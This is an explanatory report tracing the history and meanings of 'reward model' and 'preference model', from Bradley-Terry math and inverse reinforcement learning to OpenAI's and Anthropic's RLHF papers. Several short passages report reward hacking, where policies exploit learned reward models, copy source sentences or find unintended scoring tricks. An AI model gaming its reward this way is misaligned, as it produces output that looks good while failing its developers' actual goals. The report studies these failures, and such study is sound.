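# "Reward model" and "preference model": the history of the two terms and how to tell their meanings apart

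## Identifying a reward model by its input, output, training data and use

In AI training, a reward model is usually a neural network that scores another model's outputs, so that the other model can be trained to produce outputs with high scores. It is the central part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method OpenAI used to turn GPT-3, which merely continued text, into the instruction-following InstructGPT in 2022. Many papers, especially Anthropic's, call the same network a preference model. Both names also have other meanings, some older than RLHF, so a reader cannot tell from the name alone what a paper is describing.

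The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner is always in some state (its position, battery level and the dirt under its brushes) and takes actions, such as turning left. Its makers might give it one point for every gram of dirt it picks up and subtract five for every collision with the furniture. Each of these numbers is a reward. The rule that produces them is the reward function, and the vacuum cleaner's way of choosing actions is its policy. Training changes the policy to increase the return, which is the sum of rewards over time. When the agent is a language model, the policy is the language model itself, and its action is the response it writes to a prompt.

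Nobody needs to learn a reward function for the vacuum cleaner, because its makers can write one down. The same goes for many research tasks. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a simulated walking robot whose hand-made reward combines terms for staying alive, moving forward and not wasting effort. For harder tasks this approach breaks down. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, name cooking and driving as cases where a suitable rule is difficult to specify, and they add that agents tend to find ways of scoring well that the designer never intended, a problem known as reward hacking. (A vacuum cleaner with the rule above could do nicely by emptying its bag onto the carpet and starting again.)

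The same problem arises with text. ROUGE, the standard automatic measure of summary quality, compares a summary's wording with that of a human-written one, and it correlates poorly with human judgments of quality. People can still pick the better of two summaries, even if they can't define "better". In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) therefore collected more than 64,000 such choices, trained a network to predict them, and used the network's output as the reward for training a summarizer. Human judges rated the resulting summaries above those produced by optimizing ROUGE directly. The choices were noisy, though, and even the researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

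### Four questions to ask of any model

Four questions identify most objects that go by either name.

1. What does it take in? This may be the state of an environment, one response together with its prompt, two responses side by side, or a solution up to a particular reasoning step.
2. What does it put out? Usually a single score, but some models give a probability and others write out a verdict.
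3. What data did its makers train it on? They may have used demonstrations of good behavior, human comparisons, labels that mark answers as right or wrong, or rewards recorded from an environment.
4. What do people use the output for? They may train a policy on it, pick the best of several samples, filter a dataset or evaluate a finished model.

In the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe a network that takes a prompt and one response and outputs one number. They trained it on rankings by hired labelers and used its output as the reward for the policy. In a paper on language models, "reward model" without a qualifier means this kind of network.

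Use is the weakest of the four clues, because the same network can serve several purposes without becoming a different kind of model. Ouyang and colleagues also used their reward model to choose among versions of the model that they had fine-tuned on demonstrations. Two of them each spent an hour looking for a piece of text that would get plain GPT-3 to follow instructions, and the group chose the text with the highest reward-model score. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested reward models as filters for training data.

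### The standard case, step by step

A reward model has to give one score to one response, but the labelers supply only choices between responses. The bridge is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. (Ernst Zermelo had studied it in the 1920s.) The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength p, and that the probability of A winning against B is

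P(A beats B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)).

A team of strength 3 should thus beat a team of strength 1 three times out of four. A network's raw output can be negative, so the next step is to write each strength as the exponential of an unrestricted score r, that is, p = exp(r). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(A)) then gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)).

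σ is the logistic, or sigmoid, function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 and gives 0.5 at zero. The formula depends only on the difference between the scores, which equals the logarithm of the odds that a labeler will prefer A.

Training then looks for the network weights that make the labelers' recorded choices as probable as possible. Taking logarithms turns a long product of probabilities into a sum, and a minus sign turns the maximum into a minimum. For each pair, the quantity to minimize is

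loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Some papers print log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)) instead. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that the two expressions are equal, citing the InstructGPT paper for the first and a 2021 Anthropic paper for the second. The difference in formulas is therefore not evidence that one company's "reward model" differs from the other's "preference model".

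The network starts out as a language model, whose last layer converts its internal state into a score for every token (word or piece of a word) that might come next. The builders replace that layer with a small linear one, the scalar head, which converts the internal state, usually at the end of the response, into a single number. Ouyang and colleagues did this with a model of 6 billion parameters. Their labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The network scores each response separately, and only the loss compares the two scores in a pair. After training, the network can therefore score a single response, which a model that needs two responses as input cannot do.

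In one test, reward models trained on four out of five groups of labelers correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices of those labelers and 69.6% of the choices of the group left out. The training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the models had little room to do much better on this measure.

Suppose a reward model gives response A a score of 2.0 and response B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and exp(−1.5) is about 0.22, so the probability that a labeler prefers A is 1/1.22, or about 0.82. If the labeler chose A, the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20 with natural logarithms. The table shows this case and three variations.

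| Score of chosen response | Score of rejected response | Difference | Probability of the choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 12.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.18 | 1.70 |

Adding 10 to both scores leaves the probability and the loss unchanged. Doubling both scores changes the predicted probability because it widens the gap between them. So only the gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt is meaningful. A response with a score of 12 from one reward model may be worse than a response with a score of 2 from another.

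The arbitrary constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves that adding any function of the prompt alone to the scores leaves every Bradley-Terry probability unchanged, and warns against reading a reward model as "an absolute measurement device". At OpenAI, Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same for InstructGPT with their labelers' demonstrations. A negative score from the InstructGPT reward model therefore means that a response scored below the demonstrations' average, not necessarily that it is bad.

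The constant is harmless when the reward model is used to pick the best of several responses to one prompt. In theory it is harmless in RLHF too. RLHF normally includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The ideal solution that Zhao derives with this penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by an exponential of its reward, then rescales the results to sum to one. The constant is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the rescaling.

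A reward model's average score for each prompt can matter when choosing among responses to different prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used six open reward models to select the top 30% from a pool of responses to 378 prompts. They then subtracted from each score the average score of other responses to the same prompt. This kept the order within each prompt the same, but the human helpfulness ratings of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The biggest drop came from a model trained on pairwise preferences, whose loss doesn't constrain the average score for each prompt. Networks seem to learn some information about quality across prompts that their training objective doesn't require. This made raw scores useful for filtering data in this experiment, but they may not be useful with another model or dataset.

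### "Reward model" as a forecast of the environment's reward

In model-based reinforcement learning, "model" means a learned simulator of the environment. An agent can practice in the simulator instead of acting in the world if the simulator predicts both what happens next and the resulting reward. Researchers in this field call the part that predicts the reward a reward model.

*Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) describes Dreamer, an agent tested on 20 control tasks with images as input. Dreamer's simulator has a representation model, which condenses the agent's observations into a compact state; a transition model, which predicts the next state; and a reward model, which predicts the reward from the state. The training data are past actions, observations and the rewards that the environment returned. *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional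 Problems, a Survey* (2020) lists a reward model among the components of both Dreamer and its predecessor, PlaNet.

This sense is still in use. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) present Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft from recorded play alone. They fitted a reward model to the rewards in the recordings, then trained the policy to maximize that model's predictions in play simulated by a world model. Someone who looked only at how the reward model is used would mistake this for RLHF, because in both cases a policy learns to maximize the output of a learned network.

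The training data distinguish Dreamer 4's reward model from an RLHF reward model. Dreamer 4's model learns from rewards that were already defined and recorded, so each prediction has a correct value, and adding 10 to accurate predictions would make each one wrong by 10. Adding 10 to every score from an RLHF reward model would not change its loss, because the model learns from choices, which don't specify a correct score for each output.

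Yu and colleagues use "reward model" more loosely, for the reward function in the formal definition of a reinforcement learning task, whether or not it was learned from data. By their usage, the vacuum cleaner's point system would be a reward model.

### "Preference model" as a rule for how people choose

The derivation above assumes that the probability that a person prefers A to B is a logistic function of the difference between the two scores. In statistics and in the theory of reward learning, a preference model is an assumption of this kind, a formula that researchers pick before training starts.

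*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) explicitly defines "preference model." In its setting, a person compares two segments, which are short stretches of an agent's behavior, and a preference model determines the probability that the person will prefer one to the other. The loss for learning a reward function contains this probability, so computing the loss requires choosing a formula for the probability. Nearly all the recent work the paper reviewed, from Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments to InstructGPT, used the "partial return" rule, which adds up the rewards within each segment and applies the logistic function to the difference between the two sums. This is the Bradley-Terry model with the summed reward as the score.

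Knox and colleagues think the partial-return rule is flawed. In their example, one segment shows a car speeding towards a brick wall that it has not hit yet, so it has lost no points. In the other, the car escapes an imminent crash with a scrape and loses a few points. The partial-return rule predicts that people will tend to prefer the first segment. They propose a rule based on regret, which is how far a segment falls short of the best available decisions, and this rule favors the second. When they collected real human choices in a simple grid world, the regret rule predicted them better, and the reward functions learned with it led to policies that served human preferences better. The same comparisons can therefore produce different reward models under different preference models, so the two terms refer to different things here.

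Lee and colleagues use such a rule, which they call a "stochastic preference model", to generate artificial answers so that researchers can test learning algorithms without paying people. A rationality constant sets how reliably the simulated teacher picks the segment with more reward. At zero the teacher chooses at random, and as the constant grows without limit the teacher always picks the better segment. Other settings add accidental mistakes or make the teacher short-sighted. The reward function that an agent learns from these answers is separate from the preference model and has its own name.

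Knox and colleagues trace the underlying assumption to economics and psychology, where it is called the Luce-Shepard choice rule after work from the 1950s. Recent papers still use the term this way. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) lists three preference models, including partial return and regret. Its title makes sense only if a preference model is a formula for how people choose, since the idea is to get people to choose as the formula assumes they do.

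Even "Bradley-Terry preference model" is ambiguous. Zhao uses the phrase for the formula and calls the network fitted with it a "reward model", whereas Lambert gives "Preference Model" as another name for the trained Bradley-Terry network. The surrounding text usually makes the meaning clear. A parameter count, a training set or an accuracy on held-out comparisons indicates that the phrase refers to a network. If the paper gives only an equation that computes the probability of a choice from a reward function, the phrase refers to that assumed formula.

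## Dating a usage: from inverse reinforcement learning to DeepMind's 2018 agenda

Researchers were learning reward functions from people before "reward model" became the usual name for such a learned function. Russell (1998) introduced inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. IRL starts with behavior and searches for a reward function that explains it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behavior that earns a high return.

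Two years later, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presented three algorithms. Two need the agent's complete policy, and the third needs only a finite set of recorded trajectories (sequences of states and actions). Ng and Russell called what they wanted to recover a "reward function", the same term people use for a rule written by hand.

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes an early success in which researchers used recorded flights to learn an expert helicopter operator's preferences over 24 features. They then used the learned reward function to train a real remote-controlled helicopter in advanced maneuvers. RLHF has the same two steps, with human judgments in place of demonstrations. Copying the expert directly would have been simpler, but Russell argued that a reward function transfers better than a policy.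 A slight change in the environment can make a copied policy useless, while the goal stays the same.

### Why behavior does not determine the reward

A policy is optimal under a reward function if no other policy earns a higher expected return. If the reward is zero for every state and action, every policy has a return of zero, so all of them are optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is therefore consistent with any behavior, from expert piloting to driving in circles.

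More plausible reward functions can also be hard to tell apart. Arora and Doshi note that rescaling a reward function or adding a constant to it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Functions that reward different things can also lead to the same behavior. A robot vacuum that always drives along the edge of a rug may be penalized for touching the rug or rewarded for picking up the dirt that gathers along the edge.

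Ng and Russell proposed choosing a reward function that fits the observed policy and makes it beat the alternatives by the largest margin. This excludes the all-zero function, whose margin is zero, but it is a heuristic, and the agent's real reward function may have a smaller margin. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out that Russell had already noticed in 1998 that many reward functions can fit the same behavior, and that this problem remains even with perfect information about optimal behavior. Their 2021 solution applies to agents that have an incentive to keep their choices somewhat random. It requires observing such an agent pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors (the weight it gives to later rewards).

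Comparisons exclude the all-zero answer more directly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, equal scores mean that people choose between two options at random, so the all-zero answer does not fit labelers who consistently favor one.

### "Preference model" in preference-based reinforcement learning

Learning from such comparisons had been a research field of its own, called preference-based reinforcement learning, for several years before 2017. Part of its appeal was that some outcomes are hard to score with a number. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) give the example of cancer treatment in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. A patient's death should be avoided no matter what, but an infinitely negative reward breaks the standard algorithms, so the designer has to pick an arbitrary finite penalty. With preference-based learning, an expert can compare two courses of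 treatment instead of assigning a number to each outcome.

Wirth and colleagues sort the field's methods by what the algorithm learns from the expert's preferences. Some methods learn a policy directly. Wilson and colleagues did this in 2012 by treating a policy as more probable if it produced trajectories close to those the expert preferred.

Other methods learn a preference model, which in the survey's classification predicts which of two actions the expert would prefer in a given state. Fürnkranz and colleagues built one in 2012. Their algorithm sampled some states, simulated each available action several times, and derived preferences between actions from the resulting trajectories. It then trained a separate classifier for each pair of actions, and the agent chose its action by a vote among the classifiers. A vacuum cleaner that can turn left, turn right or go straight would need three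 classifiers, and "left" would win if it beat both alternatives.

Such a model never has to give "left" its own score. It could even prefer left to straight, straight to right, and right to left, a cycle that no set of individual scores can reproduce. In this report's terms, it is a pairwise preference model.

The remaining methods learn a utility function, which gives a number to a single trajectory, or to a single action in a state. In work from 2011 and 2012, Akrour and colleagues computed this number as a weighted sum of a trajectory's features. They adjusted the weights so that each preferred trajectory outscored its rival by at least one. In 2016 Wirth and colleagues also tried utilities that were not weighted sums. These utility functions most closely resemble today's reward models. Wirth and colleagues avoided the name "reward function" because the estimate can shift with the expert's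 criterion and only has to lead to the same optimal policy as the expert's true reward.

But they did not use "preference model" strictly. Elsewhere in the survey they describe preference learning in general as "inducing predictive preference models from empirical data", and those models include utility functions. In a paper from this period, the term may therefore mean any model of what someone prefers, and only the model's inputs show whether it compares two options or scores one. The definition of the field was also unsettled. Wirth and Fürnkranz wrote in a preliminary survey from 2013, *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, that it was "still unclear what exactly preference learning is".

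### TAMER's "reinforcement model"

Instead of comparing options, people can approve or disapprove of an agent's actions. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, used this kind of feedback in TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. A person watches the agent and sends positive or negative signals, for example by pressing buttons. The agent learns a model that predicts these signals from the state and the action, and takes the action with the highest predicted value. After each signal, the algorithm uses the difference between the actual and predicted values to correct the model. It ignores silence, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention or may have been satisfied and left.

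Knox and Stone called the learned predictor a "reinforcement model". Like a reward model, it takes a state and an action and outputs a number, but the agent uses it differently. A reinforcement learning agent may accept a poor reward now for better ones later, whereas a TAMER agent chooses each action only by the trainer's predicted reaction to it, on the assumption that the trainer has already taken long-term effects into account. For this reason Knox and Stone denied that the human's signals were "an exact replacement for a reward function".

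In an earlier TAMER paper, Knox and Stone wrote that the agent "models the human's reward function". By 2009 they used "reward" only for signals from the environment and always called human feedback "reinforcement".

### The "reward predictor" of 2017

Most of these methods worked on small problems, often with hand-designed features. Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied the approach to deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind. They credited Akrour and colleagues with the same basic method and described their main contribution as scaling it up.

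Their system runs three processes at once:

1. The policy acts in its environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to increase the predicted reward.
2. The system picks pairs of clips of the agent's behavior, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person chooses the better clip, declares a tie or answers "can't tell".
3. A neural network that estimates the reward at each moment of a clip learns to predict these choices, using the partial-return rule.

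The system discarded "can't tell" answers and counted a tie as half a vote for each clip. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since they sometimes click the wrong clip even when the choice is obvious. The predicted probability of a choice was therefore 0.9 times the Bradley-Terry probability plus 0.05, so it could never exceed 95%. Christiano and colleagues usually trained three predictors on different samples of the comparisons and averaged their outputs. They asked people to compare the pairs on which the predictors' outputs differed most, although on some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random.

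To test the method, Christiano and colleagues used tasks with known reward functions but hid the rewards from the agent. With 700 human comparisons, the method came close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on most of the eight simulated robotics tasks. With 1,400 artificial comparisons generated from the true reward, it did slightly better than training on the true reward. They suggest that the learned reward gave the agent more guidance because it also credited behavior that usually leads to reward.

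Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, though the agents improved substantially on most of them. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback beat ordinary training with the same type of algorithm, because the labelers rewarded any progress towards passing another car. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

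The more interesting tests had no predefined reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 human comparisons, made in less than an hour. Overall, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. *Learning through human feedback*, a DeepMind post about the same work (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), puts the share at around 0.1%. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari experiment needed about $25 of computing and, at the US minimum wage, about $36 of human labor. Cutting the amount of feedback much further would therefore have saved little money.

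However, the predictor needed new feedback throughout training. When it learned only from comparisons gathered at the start, the agent could reach situations that those comparisons didn't cover. In Pong, one such agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys.

Christiano and colleagues mostly call the network a "reward function estimate" or a "reward predictor", and the DeepMind post also uses "reward predictor". "Reward model" appears in their discussion of earlier work, in a footnote and in the conclusion, where they describe "learning a separate reward model using supervised learning". They don't define the term, which suggests that they expected readers to understand it.

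In explaining the training, they add that the reward function estimate can be interpreted as a "preference-predictor". The same network predicts rewards when the policy trains on it and, through the partial-return rule, predicts preferences when it is itself being trained. Forerunners of both later names therefore describe one object here, although "preference-predictor" is not yet "preference model", and its appearance in 2017 doesn't prove that later authors took their term from it. A survey by Wirth and colleagues from the same year discussed the network under utility functions, not preference models.

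### "Reward modeling" as the name of the whole procedure

The following year "reward model", previously used in passing, became central to a research program. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) sets out DeepMind researchers' plan for building agents that behave as their users intend. They divide the task into learning a reward function from the user's feedback ("what to achieve") and training a policy with reinforcement learning to optimize that function ("how to achieve it").

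DeepMind's 2018 agenda uses "reward modeling" for the whole procedure of training a reward model and then training a policy with it. "Reward model" means the learned network, as it does today. Later authors usually use "reward modeling" only for training the reward model. In the InstructGPT paper, for example, reward modeling is one stage and reinforcement learning is the next. The grammar of a sentence often shows which meaning is intended. "An agent trained with reward modeling" must refer to the whole procedure, because training a reward model alone doesn't produce an agent.

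The split helps to locate a failure. If an agent misbehaves, its reward model may be wrong, or the policy may have failed to optimize a good one. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues (2018), who had taught agents to play Atari games from a mixture of human preferences and demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. As training went on, the agent's performance rose according to the reward model but fell sharply according to the real game score. The policy was optimizing well, so the fault lay in the reward model. Leike and colleagues suggest that such exploitation of the reward model may be the greatest weakness of their approach.

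The plan assumes that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. In support of the first assumption, Leike and colleagues argue that most people manage to understand what others want, and that neural networks have learned other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, from enough labeled examples. They admit that the second assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer can be as hard as finding it, but they think it holds if the user also asks for an explanation.

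Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modeling for results that are too complicated for a person to judge alone. For example, a user who wants to train an agent to write fantasy novels would take far too long to read and grade every draft. So the user first trains simpler agents, also with reward modeling, to summarize the plot, check the grammar or follow the development of the characters. These assistants help the user evaluate the novels, and the user's evaluations train the novel-writing agent's reward model. That agent could later help evaluate something harder. It is an open question whether the assistants' mistakes grow from one round to the next or whether the process can correct them.

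After Vika (2018) announced the paper on the forum LessWrong in *New safety research agenda*, the commenter Wei Dai asked whether the plan was a subset of Paul Christiano's existing agenda. Dai wrote that Christiano had already suggested applying reward modeling recursively, in a post that the DeepMind group had perhaps not read. Leike replied that he was "not entirely sure" how the two were related. While developing their own proposal, his group had understood Christiano's, iterated amplification, to be something quite different.

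Christiano described iterated amplification as a general framework that alternates between two steps. Amplification makes an agent more capable, for example by letting it split a task into parts and call on copies of itself. Distillation then trains a new, efficient agent to match the result. He wrote that recursive reward modeling fits this framework, though he understood that the DeepMind group had arrived at it "mostly independently". Leike and colleagues had also called it an instance of iterated amplification in their paper, so Dai had a point about the recursive idea.

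The thread also shows how loosely people used the terms. Vika announced a paper with "reward modeling" in its title as an agenda "on reward learning". Christiano wrote "recursive reward modeling" and "recursive reward learning" in consecutive sentences about the same proposal. Authors who distinguish the two use "reward learning" as the broader term, which also covers IRL, but in a text from 2018 the choice of term is weak evidence that the method is different.

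## Deciding whether a "preference model" is a reward model

By 2018 DeepMind's researchers were calling the learned network a reward model, and OpenAI's researchers used the same name when they applied the method to language models. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, called the network a preference model. Other authors have since used "preference model" for networks that don't give one score to one response.

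### OpenAI's name describes the network's use

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. Labelers saw four continuations at a time and picked the best. (In early experiments the researchers had asked for absolute numbers, but people found it hard to give consistent ones.) The network that learned from these choices is a "model of reward" in the abstract and a "reward model" in the description of the method. If r is the network's score for a response, the predicted probability that a labeler picks response b is

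P(b) = exp(r_b) / (exp(r_1) + exp(r_2) + exp(r_3) + exp(r_4)).

With two options instead of four, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

After training on 5,000 such choices, the new model wrote continuations that people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. But the summarization models, trained on 60,000 choices, learned to copy whole sentences from the source text, possibly because labelers treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. The reward model had learned to predict the labelers' choices, and those choices did not quite match what the researchers wanted.

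Stiennon and colleagues (2020) and Ouyang and colleagues (2022) both abbreviated "reward model" to "RM". Stiennon and colleagues train theirs "to predict the log odds that this summary is the better one", and their introduction puts "reward" in quotation marks when it refers to the network's score. OpenAI named the network for its use as a reward, while "preference model" would describe what it learns to predict.

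### Anthropic's preference model has the same design

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, describe a preference model that outputs one score at the last token of a text. They use the same loss as OpenAI used for pairs, which they credit to Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper. One of their datasets was the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had released. OpenAI therefore used "reward model" and Anthropic used "preference model" for models with the same data, loss and type of output.

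Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shorten "preference model" to "PM" and use the model's score as the reward for training an assistant. They also write that the InstructGPT team, Ouyang and colleagues, "did not train preference models larger than 6B parameters", although that team had called those networks reward models. Bai and colleagues evidently saw no difference in kind between a preference model and a reward model.

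| Paper | Name of the network | Labelers' task | Largest network | Reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Reward model | Pick the best of four | 774 million parameters | Yes |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Reward model (RM) | Pick the better of two | 6.7 billion | Yes |
| Askell and colleagues, 2021 | Preference model | Varies by dataset | 52 billion | No |
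| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Reward model (RM) | Rank four to nine | 6 billion | Yes |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Preference model (PM) | Pick the more helpful, or the more harmful, of two | 52 billion | Yes |

An Anthropic preference model can be trained on comparisons that no person made. Askell and colleagues turned right-or-wrong labels into comparisons by ranking a question followed by the correct label above the same question followed by the wrong one. They did the same with code, pairing functions that passed their tests with functions that failed. A reader can infer from the name "preference model" that the data came in pairs, but not that a person chose between them.

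### What Askell and colleagues were comparing

Askell and colleagues did no reinforcement learning. They wanted to know when it pays to teach a model the difference between good and bad examples instead of only showing it good ones, and they compared three training objectives:

- Imitation learning trains a language model to reproduce the good example.
- Binary discrimination trains a model to tell correct examples from incorrect ones.
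- Ranked preference modeling trains a model to give the better of two examples a higher score, where quality is a matter of degree.

In practice, the researchers used the same network and loss for binary discrimination and ranked preference modeling, so only the data differed. They had six binary datasets, including the code and several sets of moral judgments, and three ranked datasets, which covered summaries, sensible continuations of everyday events, and which of two situations is more pleasant. Models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. To make an imitation-trained model choose between two answers, the researchers generally took the answer that the model gave the higher average log-probability per token.

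Preference models did much better than imitation on the ranked datasets, and their advantage often grew with model size. On the binary datasets, the two performed about equally well. Askell and colleagues point out that with ranked data, imitation must either use only the best examples or also train on mediocre ones.

Three ranked datasets is a small sample, and the categories can blur, since code can be judged by whether it passes a test or by its quality, which is a matter of degree. The binary result also differed from recent experiments with math problems, in which a discriminator had outperformed imitation. Askell and colleagues suspect that imitation did better in their case because their models had already been trained on a lot of Python.

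### Why the names differ

Askell and colleagues don't explain why they chose the term "preference model", so any account of their motive is an inference from the texts. They knew the older term, "reward model". Dario Amodei and Tom Brown co-wrote the 2019 OpenAI paper and both Anthropic papers, and Amanda Askell also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper.

The 2021 paper probably uses the term "preference model" because of its subject. As the name of a training objective, "preference modeling" pairs naturally with "imitation learning", and there was no policy to train with the scores. According to a footnote, the scores "could then be used as reward signals", and the discussion anticipates preference models that are "re-purposed as reward models". In these passages, a preference model is a kind of network that might later be used as a reward model. But the paper also mentions "preference models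 for reinforcement learning from human feedback", so it does not maintain this distinction consistently.

Bai and colleagues used reinforcement learning but still called their models "preference models". They had some reason to, because they also treated score differences as predictions of people's choices and tested those predictions. For models trained only on helpfulness comparisons, the predictions matched people's choices very closely. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident, as people agreed with them a little more often than predicted.

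A score that predicts choices well may still be a poor reward. Bai and colleagues use the score directly as the reward for simplicity, following earlier work, though they write that there is "no good reason" to do so. If one policy's responses all score 0, and another's score 3 half the time and −3 the other half, both policies earn the same average reward. A developer who worries about harmful answers should still favor the first. Bai and colleagues suggest that penalizing bad behavior more heavily might improve the worst outputs. A developer who did this would need separate names for the preference score and the reward, because they would be different numbers.

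The predictions also become less reliable as a policy learns to maximize them. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a preference model on each half, and used one model as the reward. The two models gave similar scores at first, but after about 150,000 training samples the one used as the reward gave higher scores than the other, probably because the policy had begun to exploit mistakes specific to that model.

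These papers are evidence of how the two companies used the terms from 2019 to 2022. In a more recent paper or system card (the report a company publishes about a new model), the network's inputs and outputs are a safer guide to what the term means than the company's name.

### Does "preference model" promise too much?

In a 2023 Interconnects blog post, *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models*, Lambert argued that the phrase "preference model" implies a "complete and consistent" account of people's values, which the networks given that name don't provide. In his view, a real preference model would capture an individual user, whereas a reward model scores an outcome for the whole system of model and user. He also expected chatbot companies to start learning from behavior, such as closing the tab halfway through an answer or clicking "regenerate". He argued that calling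 a network trained on such signals a preference model would be like calling TikTok's video recommendation model one.

The companies' own papers partly support his view. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, so it matters whose preferences a model has learned. Bai and colleagues' preference models scored a fluent but inaccurate explanation of US presidential elections much higher than an honest "I don't know". Ouyang and colleagues caution that their method aligns a model with the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than with human values in general.

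But preferences are narrower than values, and a model can predict people's choices without fully describing what they care about. Lambert's distinction between preferences and behavior is also hard to maintain because, as a commenter on the Interconnects post observed, economists use the term "revealed preferences" for preferences inferred from what people do. "Reward model" can mislead too, by suggesting that a higher score is always desirable. Lambert's objection is a good reason to ask whose choices a network has learned to predict, but a weaker reason to avoid the term "preference model."

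He also complained that these models lack the decision theory that would enable properties like transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. But a network that gives each response one score always follows this rule, even if the people whose choices it learns from don't.

### Preference models that need two responses

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) uses "preference model" in a stricter sense, for a model that takes a prompt x and two responses, y and y′, and outputs P(y ≻ y′ | x), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. The paper contrasts this with a reward model, which takes one response. A model that takes two responses is a pairwise preference model. Other signs of one are a description of how the two responses are joined into a single input or a discussion of which response comes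 first. Anthropic's "PM score", by contrast, is assigned to a single response.

Munos and colleagues give an example in which the difference matters. Three equally large groups of people compare three responses. Each group has a firm opinion about one pair and chooses at random in the other two pairs.

| Comparison | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y2 beats y1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
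| y1 beats y3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| y3 beats y2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |

A pairwise preference model can simply learn the three probabilities in the last column. A reward model can't, because they form a cycle.

Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores reproduce each response's average win rate against the responses in the training data. Suppose the three responses are equally common. Each wins 2/3 of the time against one rival, 1/3 against the other, and 1/2 against a copy of itself, so its average win rate is 1/2. If the scores differed, the response with the highest score would have a predicted average above 1/2. The scores must therefore be equal, and the best-fitting reward model predicts 1/2 for every pair.

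The problem might not be obvious from the training loss. The reward model's average loss on comparisons between different responses is 0.69, compared with 0.64 for a model that predicts all three probabilities correctly.

Cycles can arise even if each person's preferences are consistent, a result known in voting theory as Condorcet's paradox. In another example from Munos and colleagues, three people rank three responses from best to worst. The first ranks them y3, y1, y2; the second, y2, y3, y1; and the third, y1, y2, y3. Two of the three prefer y1 to y2, two prefer y2 to y3, and two prefer y3 to y1.

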